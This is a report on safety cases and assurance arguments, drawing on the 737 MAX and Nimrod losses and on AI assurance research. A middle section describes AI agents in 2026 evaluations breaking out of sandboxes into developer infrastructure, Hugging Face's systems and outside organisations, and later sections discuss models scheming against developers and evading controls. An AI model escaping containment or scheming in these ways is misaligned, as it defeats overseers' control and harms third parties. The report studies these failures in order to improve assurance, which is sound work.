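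The report separately grades how AI is used, from making decisions within a safety function to lying outside it, where sufficient separation by the designers prevents the AI from affecting it. If the manufacturer added an independent guard, the pump's network would move towards the outside position and need far less credit of its own. A network that could overwrite the guard's memory would not be sufficiently separated. The successor to TR 5469, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification that sets out requirements as well as guidance.

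In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles as a publicly available specification, a form it uses when industry needs a document before a full standard is ready. Carmakers who follow it build an assurance argument for a vehicle's AI elements, supported by evidence from the whole life cycle, much as in AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues list ISO/PAS 8800 among the guidance their method has supported.

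Aviation authorities have traditionally given the most credit to development practice, and they are cautious about extending that credit to AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's first detailed proposal on AI trustworthiness, put forward in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them and leaves more autonomous ones for later. The runway study mentioned above is more ambitious because it addresses the highest assurance level, but it is a research report built around an example, not an approval.

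A similar scale appears in naval engineering. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) describes a framework at the defence company Thales that aligns with AMLAS and becomes stricter as people move from approving each action to supervising from a distance. The framework also includes watchdogs, health monitoring and fault-tolerant operation, so the argument does not depend only on the development record.

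In Britain's nuclear industry, a record like the one AMLAS produces would count towards the regulator's demand for good production, and tests by people outside the development team would count towards its demand for independent checks. The Adelard study, which reached its third version in March 2026, doesn't commit the regulator to a policy. If the regulator kept both demands for a reactor component like the pump's network, neither an excellent training record nor a long clean test run could make up for the lack of the other.

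## What accidents and incidents show about limits that failed

After an accident, investigators can compare what engineers assumed with what happened, and can often find the step in the argument that was wrong. The goals and assumptions below are reconstructed from such findings, not quoted from the companies' documents. They are set out as the pump's manufacturer might write them in GSN.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

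Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two flights died. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and on both, a false sensor reading caused an automatic function to push the nose down repeatedly.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. These engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow when the aircraft nears a stall or manoeuvres hard, according to the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). MCAS corrected the feel by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack,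 the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was high.

MCAS was conventional software, with rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. The accidents are therefore evidence about how engineers justify a limit on authority, not about machine learning.

#### An assessment of a smaller function

Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development by extending it to lower speeds and raising its maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), as quoted by AirInsight. MCAS needed a larger movement at low speed because control surfaces have less effect there. Two senior managers approved the low-speed redesign on 30 March 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the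 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing's safety assessment did not keep up. The company had rated an unintended MCAS movement as "major", which did not require it to analyse the failure more rigorously. The rating depended partly on how quickly pilots would react. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that certain failures count as "catastrophic" if pilots need ten seconds or more to counter them. Boeing decided that pilots would need four seconds or less. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and had found the condition catastrophic. The House Committee found that Boeing cited this result in an internal document in 2015 and in six updates, but never gave it to the FAA.

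Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments after it expanded MCAS, Aviation Week reports. Nor did it test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in a simulator, or look at repeated false activations, according to AirlineRatings' account of the Indonesian findings. The argument for MCAS therefore amounted to something like this:

- Goal B1: Pilots can always keep control of the aircraft after MCAS fails.
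  - Assumption BA1: Pilots counter a false command within about four seconds.
  - Assumption BA2 (unstated): A failure has the effect of a single command.
  - Goal B2: Pilots can counter a single command of up to 2.5 degrees.
    - Solution BSn1: Simulator trials and hazard assessment from before the expansion.

BSn1, the evidence for the limit claimed in B2, describes an earlier and weaker version of MCAS. Goal G10 in the pump's argument, that run R1 used network version 2.1, is there to prevent this kind of mismatch. BA1 conflicted with a result in Boeing's files. BA2 was the most harmful because of it, a limit on one command looked like a limit on MCAS as a whole.

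#### Repeated commands from one sensor

Pressing and releasing the electric trim switch reset MCAS, and if the false reading persisted, MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later. The FAA found that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If each command moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees each time, then after four rounds it is four degrees from where it started, further than any single command could have moved it.

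On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The FAA concluded that the accumulated movement was more than pilots could counter with the elevator, the hinged surface that the control column moves. The 2.5-degree limit applied only to each command, and nothing in the function limited the total, so MCAS's authority was not bounded. The pump would have the same defect if it had L1 but not L2, or if an ordinary action by the patient reset the guard's count to zero.

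The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was a replacement that a workshop had miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The pilots were the safeguard against a false command, but the same bad reading set off other warnings that they had to handle at the same time. In effect, the safeguard depended on the same sensor as MCAS. A simulator trial in which the stabiliser moves and nothing else goes wrong would make the pilots' task look easier than it was. The US accident investigation agency, NTSB, addressed the effect of multiple alerts in a September 2019 report on the assumptions behind safety assessments, which made seven recommendations to the FAA.

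The pilots also lacked information that a guard would need. About three hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The House Committee could not determine whether the technical pilot knew about it. A software fault had also disabled the warning that the two sensors disagreed, except on aircraft with a separate optional feature. Lion Air had not bought that feature, and the Indonesian investigators concluded that the missing warning contributed to the crash, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).

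#### Questions that engineers had asked

Boeing staff had questioned most of these assumptions. In December 2015, an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either accident. That month, an engineer also asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, but added that a pilot who kept resisting MCAS could gradually end up with "a large mistrim", meaning a stabiliser far from its proper position.

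In GSN's dialectic extension, each of these questions would be a challenge to part of the argument. The reply about shutting down would be a counter-challenge with no solution beneath it, and a reviewer could have asked for the test report. The reply about a large mistrim is a concession that BA2 is false.

#### The revised limits

The FAA required changes that remove most of the safety argument's dependence on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and it stops moving the stabiliser before the pilots run out of the elevator travel they need to control the aircraft.

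The last of these changes fully bounds authority because it limits the total effect of any number of commands to what the pilots can overcome. When Boeing and the FAA searched the rest of the trim system for other failures that needed a prompt response, they found an extremely unlikely one in the flight control computers, and Boeing added a monitor that shuts down the resulting commands. The aircraft's safety argument had therefore relied on assumption BA1 for more than MCAS.

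### The Nimrod safety case

A limit can also fail when a full safety case exists. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot cross-feed pipes, part of the aircraft's hot-air system. The fire started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

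The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the safety case with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "lamentable" and found that it was riddled with errors and missed the key dangers. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* reports that the work was rushed and badly managed, and that in 2004 BAE Systems gave officials and QinetiQ a misleading impression about the assessment of the hot-air pipes. The officer who signed off the safety case had not checked it carefully.

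The claimed limit here was on a hazard, not on the commands of a component. A simplified version of the argument would be:

- Goal N1: The Nimrod is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Strategy NS1: Argument over each identified hazard.
    - Assumption NA1: The list of hazards is complete.
    - Goal N2: Leaking fuel will not ignite on the hot-air pipes.
      - Solution NSn1: Assessment of the hot-air pipes.

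If a case misses key dangers, NA1 is false. The misleading impression about the pipes concerns NSn1, because a reader who sees the title of an assessment assumes that the assessment is finished and that its result supports the goal above. In the pump's argument, goal G5, that the guard survives the failure of other parts, is still marked as undeveloped. If the manufacturer replaced that mark with the title of a half-finished fault analysis, the argument would be worse even though the diagram would look more complete.

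Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that the British military had required safety cases only since 2002, and describes the Review's main complaint as a culture of "paper safety". Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. A shorter case written by the people who operate the aircraft would make gaps easier to find, but it could omit a hazard as easily as a long one.

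The same weaknesses occur well outside engineering. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, compares the Nimrod case with the food safety plan of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The plan gave a physically impossible cooling rate for meat and left out bought-in products, which were the source of the outbreak, and inspectors noticed neither error. Anyone could have disproved the cooling rate with a thermometer. The omission is harder to spot because a reviewer has to know enough about the business to notice what is missing.

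### AI agents that left their test environments

In 2026, AI agents reached external systems during tests run by the agents' developers. These events are evidence about whether claimed boundaries hold. None of the tests took place in a safety-critical installation, so they provide little evidence of how often an agent would endanger anyone's life.

The best-documented case involved Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models in a sandbox that was meant to be separate from its internal systems and the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models got past the controls and broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the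 tests.

The claimed limit was that nothing an agent did during a test could affect a system outside the sandbox, based on the controls OpenAI had built. This relied on the false belief that those controls could contain agents as capable as the ones being tested. Someone writing the case in GSN could easily record that belief as an assumption attached to the test plan, "The sandbox is isolated", but a GSN assumption is by definition unsupported. The belief needed to be a goal with its own evidence, because OpenAI had switched off other safeguards and was relying on the sandbox to compensate.

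There had been warnings about this belief too. OpenAI's technical report says that agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage on an internal system in early July. Either event would have justified challenging the claim of isolation. The report also argues that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the July attack as unsafe. That may be right, but it doesn't show that anyone would have acted on the alert before the agents reached Hugging Face.

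OpenAI was wrong about its boundary for a second time on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. An argument that relied on those 35 seconds would need another goal about how long people take to notice a problem and give the instruction, and Boeing's argument failed at a similar point.

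In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a comparable failure, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (reported by Anadolu Agency). The word "misconfigured" suggests that the boundary in place differed from the one the evaluators thought they had. The equivalent for the pump would be a sound proof about the guard's rules, with the wrong version of the guard installed on the chip.

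OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now uses several layers of isolation for training, cuts it off from the live internet and monitors the models. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. As with any directed search, failing to find an escape does not establish a failure rate, and a more capable model might find a route that the current ones missed.

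### OpenAI's call for safety cases

Eight days after the September incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run for frontier models (the most capable ones). OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. It attributed the difficulty to the complex behaviour that emerges at each new level of capability.

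The proposal covers alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal applies only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Developers would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, which affects whether a clean test record applies to real use.

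Several of the procedures described by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, address weaknesses that the aircraft investigations exposed:

- Someone other than the authors writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team has to respond to it.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
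- If a new discovery could invalidate the case, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.

The dissent report would formally record questions like those Boeing's engineers raised and require an answer. The automatic pause does the reverse of MCAS, which kept moving the stabiliser in the dangerous direction when the pilots responded slowly. The plan for new discoveries corresponds to the reassessment that Boeing omitted after its redesign. However, the reviewers with a veto all work for the company that wants the run to continue, so they are less independent than an outside regulator.

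These procedures govern who examines the argument and what happens when it fails. Evidence that a sandbox holds still has to come from analysis, proof or testing. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it has introduced safety cases, but this does not show that they have reached the level of rigour it set as a goal in September. Zvi, an outside commentator, judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried it out, but did not know whether it would be enough.

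### What accident records cannot show

Investigators study limits that failed but rarely learn how often similar limits held, because people have less reason to record an uneventful flight. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, regained control and landed safely. The captain's report didn't mention the nose-down movements or the switches, so the maintenance engineer did not realise how serious the fault was, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

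That flight is known only because the next one crashed. Pilots contained the false commands on one of the three flights and failed on the other two, but this does not mean that they would fail two times in three, because other crews may have handled the fault without anyone connecting it to MCAS. Even an exact count of flights would leave the accident rate very uncertain. If the accidents are independent, two of them are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying rate that would produce anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 accidents over the same period. According to Good Morning America, an FAA risk report estimated that there could be more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if MCAS stayed unchanged. This estimate depends on a model of future flights and faults as well as on the accident record. To work out a rate for the agents, developers would have to publish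 how many comparable tests there were in which the agents stayed within their boundaries, and the rate would apply only to models of similar ability.

Accident records also do not show whether a better argument would have prevented the loss. The Indonesian investigators found nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Malaysiakini reports that one investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, said that without any one of the nine, "maybe the accident wouldn't have occurred". If he is right, stating assumption BA2 explicitly and testing it might have prevented the crash, but so might calibrating the sensor correctly or getting a full report from the previous crew. Boeing's engineers put several of the right questions in writing, but the answers they received did not change the design. The Nimrod was lost even though it had a safety case and an independent adviser.

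Hindsight makes the decisive assumption look more obvious than it was. The House Committee's staff collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and they knew what they were looking for when they read emails about sensors and repeated activations. An engineer in 2016 would have seen those messages among many other concerns, most of which never led to an accident. For the Nimrod, even the physical evidence is incomplete. According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Investigators therefore had to rely heavily on photographs and recovered recording equipment.

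To measure whether better safety cases prevent accidents, researchers would need to compare similar projects with stronger and weaker cases, including the many projects that investigators have no reason to investigate because they never had an accident.

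## What studies of assurance arguments themselves have found

Nobody seems to have made that comparison. Researchers have mostly studied the smaller question of whether writing an argument down in a structured form helps people judge it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that supporters have justified safety cases partly with theories of argument, such as the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's, and partly with plausible, common-sense reasons. A reviewer of the pump, for instance, would plausibly spot the leap from 10,000 clean days to "never" sooner in a diagram than in a hundred pages of prose, but someone would have to test that prediction.

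Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN. Such wide use shows that the people who build and approve aircraft accept the notation, but not how many errors it helped them find.

### Faulty reasoning in real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease, 2006) reviewed three published safety arguments for large European projects. Two concerned air traffic, including one for a plan to let airliners cruise 1,000 feet apart vertically instead of 2,000. The third concerned a Swiss repository for nuclear waste. The researchers found several kinds of faulty reasoning and combined them with fallacies from general works on argument into a list of 33 for safety engineers to look out for.

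The first draft of the pump's case contains at least two of the fallacies on the list, because its sample is too small to justify "never" and is also unrepresentative. The list also includes arguing from ignorance, such as claiming that a fault doesn't exist because nobody has reported it.

The review shows that large organisations can publish arguments with logical errors even when they need approval for a major project, but three cases are too few to show how common such errors are. The researchers also decided for themselves what counted as a fallacy, and readers can disagree about whether an author omitted a step because it was obvious or because there was no good reason for it. A fallacy doesn't mean that the system is dangerous. Goal G1, for example, could be true even though the first draft's argument for it is bad. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show whether engineers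 who write ordinary reports make more or fewer errors.

### Experiments and interviews

A controlled experiment could test whether reviewers judge a safety argument more accurately from a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram or from prose. Researchers would plant known errors in a safety case, give half the reviewers a GSN diagram and the other half the same argument in prose, and count the real errors and false alarms each group reports. There seems to be no good experiment of this kind with practising reviewers and a full-sized case.

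One reason may be that such a study would need many reviewers. If half of the prose readers and 65% of the diagram readers noticed the leap to "never", the study would need about 170 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several errors in each assurance case would reduce that number. Students are easier to recruit, but few know enough about real systems to notice what an argument has left out.

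*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers first have to find the argument in this material, and some end up commenting on the presentation instead of the reasoning. A diagram might ease this problem, but a tidy one could also make a weak argument look stronger than it is, so an experiment on diagrams would have to account for both effects.

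Practitioners' opinions are better documented. In the NASA report *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) examined more than 50 published sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They grouped the claims people make for assurance cases into seven main benefits and set out the evidence for and against each. For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts. The interviewees generally found assurance cases useful for explaining safety arguments to people from other disciplines and for managing safety issues, but complained about weak software tools, a poor fit with the rest of development and a shortage of experienced staff.

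About twenty interviewees can't represent several industries, and people who have spent years writing safety cases have reason to value them. Interviews are also better evidence of whether a safety case communicates well than of whether it is accurate. A doctor and a motor engineer can tell a researcher that the diagram helped them both understand the pump's case, but they can't report an error they both missed.

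### Putting a number on confidence

A reviewer who finds no error in an argument still has to decide how much to trust its conclusion. Some researchers have proposed calculating this by giving each subclaim a confidence score and combining the scores up the diagram, but the result depends heavily on the method used to combine them.

Goal G2, that the guard keeps delivery within the limits, needs all four of the goals beneath it, G3 to G6. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each. If the four doubts are independent, confidence in G2 is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If anything that made one goal false would make all of them false, confidence in G2 is 95%. If the assessor doesn't know how the doubts are related, they can only be sure that confidence in G2 is at least 80%, because the four 5% doubts might not overlap. With twenty goals at 95% each, independent doubts would leave confidence of only 36%,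 and the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

Other calculations use the weakest subclaim or an average. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a service function may be able to run the motor without the guard, and the assessor's confidence in G3 falls to 10%:

| Rule for combining the four goals | All four at 95% | G3 at 10%, the others at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 95% | 74% |
| Weakest goal | 95% | 10% |
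| Multiplication, with unrelated doubts | 81% | 9% |
| Guaranteed minimum, with no assumption | 80% | 0% |

G2 can't be more likely than G3, because G2 is true only if G3 is, so the 74% is wrong. The other rules give more sensible answers here, but none of them lowers the result when a goal is missing. If the manufacturer had never thought of G3, multiplying the remaining three figures would give 86% instead of 81%, although the argument would be worse.

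An assessor also can't copy the 95% from goal G7 into such a calculation, because it isn't the probability that the claim is true.

Graydon and Holloway (2017), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods. Some used Bayesian networks, which describe how the probability of one claim depends on others. Others used Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted instead of splitting it all between "true" and "false". The inventors had usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway altered these examples and got implausible results from all twelve. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

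Graydon and Holloway's tests don't prove that every method of calculating confidence in an assurance argument must fail. They judged for themselves which results were implausible, and a better method might pass. To validate a method, researchers would have to compare its numbers with how often the claims turned out to be true. For the most critical systems, failures are too rare for this to be practical, and the same problem limits testing.

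In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to assess confidence in an argument that an advanced AI model couldn't give dangerous help with cyberattacks because it lacked the ability. They found it difficult to put numbers on their confidence, but trying helped them improve the argument. For the argument's lowest-level claims, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Their experts were all language models. Using models makes an estimate easier to repeat and inspect, but not necessarily more accurate, because models trained on similar text may share a mistaken belief.

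### Removing defeaters first

Barrett, Fox and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2021. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's three views of an argument. In the positive view, assessors check that the logic is valid and that evidence supports the lowest claims. In the negative view, they search for defeaters and try to resolve them. In the third, they consider the doubts and risks that remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that they have searched so thoroughly that they don't expect new information to change the decision.

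Suppose an engineer suspects that changing the pump's battery erases the guard's record of deliveries. With a purely numerical method, the engineer could slightly lower the confidence in assumption A1, perhaps from 95% to 90%. Under Assurance 2.0, the engineers would change a battery and check whether the record was still there. If it had disappeared, they would store it in permanent memory and test again. They would use numerical confidence only for doubts they couldn't settle.

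Assurance 2.0 stops a known fault from becoming a small deduction in a calculation. Engineers can still miss a fault, even if they resolve every defeater on their list. Searching for defeaters also takes time, so Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose a way for developers to decide which ones to investigate first. No experiment appears to have compared the errors left by Assurance 2.0 with those left by an ordinary review.

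Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, ask how much the search for defeaters adds to the safety analysis that engineers already do. Some published defeaters are ways for equipment to fail, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary hazard analysis should include. Somebody needs to show that defeaters work as well as any part of that analysis they replace or, if they are an extra step, that the additional errors they reveal justify the cost.

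### Confirmation bias

The search for defeaters is partly a response to criticism from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and trust evidence for what one already believes. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

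In the pump example, an author who needs to support goal G9, that the days in run R1 are a random sample, will probably look for a simulator validation report. Someone whose job is to disprove G9 is more likely to read the simulator's specification closely and discover that the simulated sensor never loses contact.

Supporters of safety cases reply that the method can include this opposition. GSN can record challenges, Assurance 2.0 requires people to look for them, and an independent reviewer has less reason to want the argument to succeed. Some psychological evidence supports this. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students with strong views on the death penalty evidence on both sides. The students tended to judge the evidence for their own side more favourably. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference, but asking them whether they would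 have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite greatly reduced the bias. However, the students were not under the commercial and deadline pressures that developers of safety cases can face.

Direct evidence from safety cases is weaker. The Nimrod's independent adviser and the questions from Boeing's engineers did not prevent accidents. This suggests that recording a challenge is not enough unless someone has the authority to delay the project until the challenge has a good answer. But accident records can't show how often a reviewer's challenge has led engineers to correct a dangerous design.

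People who work on advanced AI have begun to have the same argument. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They attribute part of the disagreement to AI developers' habit of writing the case at the end.

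*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* argues that writing a case makes researchers state their assumptions and consider rare failures, but that setting out to argue for safety may encourage them to reason towards the answer they want. The article quotes Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, who expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking. He says that safety cases helped him see that a problem can be too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in use, which is also the problem with run R1. His report is sincere, but people are poor judges of their own biases, so it can't answer Leveson's criticism.

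### Whether the method transfers to highly capable AI

Much of the recent work on safety cases for advanced AI builds on *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues. In their approach, a developer divides the AI system into subsystems, such as an agent and the classifier that monitors it. The developer argues that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, then considers how subsystems might cause one together, and records the resulting argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

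Feakins and colleagues argue that this work uses the term "safety case" but omits much of the practice. They mainly object that AI developers mostly try to justify a release after building the model. In other industries, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft safety, for example, depends on careful engineering choices throughout development as well as on test flights. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence might include what the developer removed from the training data to limit dangerous knowledge, and why.

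Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes, which they define as events causing billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. But a model that pursues the wrong goal has the same fault whether the damage is large or small. It's unclear at what point such a fault would enter the hazard analysis, or who would decide. In another published case, the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The first draft of the pump's case contained the same mistake in a claim that used the word "never".

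These criticisms are convincing as a comparison with established practice, but it is less certain that following that practice would make the cases sound. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a GSN argument whose top goal is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The argument covers two hazardous events under that goal: deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

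One of the results they draw on comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. A training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10% to under 1% in the tested situations. That is a large improvement, but even a rate well below 1% couldn't support a goal that allows no exceptions.

Feakins and colleagues leave a similar gap in their treatment of very large harms. If a model has even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, multiplying that chance by the size of the harm seems to give an infinite risk. They suggest the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing risk when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is disproportionate if the harm is infinite, so the company would first have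 to agree on a finite value for the harm.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that there is no reason to use safety cases in AI if none of the techniques carry over from other industries. Their argument also depends on the techniques having worked in those industries, and the reviews and interviews described above provide only limited evidence that they did. Aircraft engineers can usually use physics and experience to explain how a design choice affects safety, but an AI developer may not be able to predict the effect of changing the training data.

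Austin Long, a doctoral student in the same safety assurance community at York, is more doubtful about the transfer. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) begins with the system boundary, which separates what a designer treats as the system from its environment. Nobody deals with some of the risks if the boundary is too narrow, and the designer has to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. Engineers also have to define harm, choose the operating conditions and, usually, assume that people will use the system as intended.

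Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. He identifies them with agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is and how it pursues goals. If he is right, following established practice more closely, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, won't be enough.

The boundary around the original pump is fairly easy to draw: it includes the network, guard and motor, and leaves the patient outside. But if the language model that reads patients' messages can also reply, it might persuade a patient to switch off the guard, even though it can't command the motor directly. Authority covers only effects that need nobody else's consent, so if the patient agreed and an overdose followed, the model would have caused it while staying within its stated authority. If the manufacturer moved the patient inside the boundary,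 it would have to argue about the behaviour of someone it doesn't control.

Harm could be just as difficult to define. An overdose is plainly harmful, but people may disagree about whether it is harmful for patients to rely on the model's advice so much that they stop learning to manage their diabetes. These problems affect some claims more than others. The manufacturer can define L1, a maximum rate at the motor, without resolving any of them, but would find it much harder to define "no catastrophic impact" for a model that millions of people talk to.

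A capable model may also try to defeat the safeguards around it, whereas most safety engineering deals with complicated equipment that has no aims of its own. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* works through an optimistic case in which favourable evidence reduces the chance of scheming to about 3%. Reaching a 0.25% risk of existential catastrophe would still require an argument strong enough to reduce the risk about thirteenfold. The developer could argue either that scheming is even less likely or that the model remains under control despite it. Showing control would require something like the pump's guard, but one that a capable model couldn't get round. The probabilities are one person's judgement, not measurements, but they illustrate how much a safety case has to establish when nobody knows the model's aims.

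### Language models as authors and reviewers

Some researchers hope that language models can make safety cases cheaper or find errors that people miss. Graydon and Lehman of NASA found 14 publications on the idea. Seven proposed using models to write all or part of an argument, six to suggest defeaters and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described a study of how well this worked.

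Four of the publications tested the models by asking them questions. One group asked 13 questions about assurance notation, such as whether a goal can have several children, and made six requests for small examples. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in manuals on the internet. A model can also answer correctly that a goal goes in a rectangle but be unable to determine whether the goal is true.

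Six studies tested whether a model could reproduce something that people had written. In one, a model had to find defeaters for 58 claims in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. It fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had identified. However, the examples in these studies came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have reproduced text from that data. The cases were also small academic examples, much simpler than those for real aircraft. Scoring by resemblance also gives a model no credit for a genuine defeater that the human experts overlooked.

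Other studies compared models or ways of instructing them. These comparisons can show which works best, but even the best may not be good enough. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability carries over to full safety arguments in any field. They also want researchers to compare models with unaided people and with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

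Yu and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers of four published GSN cases, including one for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The models reviewed each case for comprehension, correct form, completeness of expression and strength of argument. With three types of instruction and five runs of each, there were 960 reviews.

The models gave similar average ratings, all between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (full of errors), but they disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement scored between −0.16 and 0.15 on a measure where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. At least some of the models must therefore have been wrong about the quality of the cases, even if each gave a confident explanation.

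Detailed instructions made the reviews much more informative. The most successful model, DeepSeek-R1, flagged that the goal "Overinfusion is mitigated" in the painkiller pump's case had no support. This was useful, although a conventional program could also have found the problem by listing every goal with nothing beneath it. All four models sometimes produced false information, such as elements that weren't in the diagram. Some missed duplicated labels when asked to list them all, a task a conventional program could do without error.

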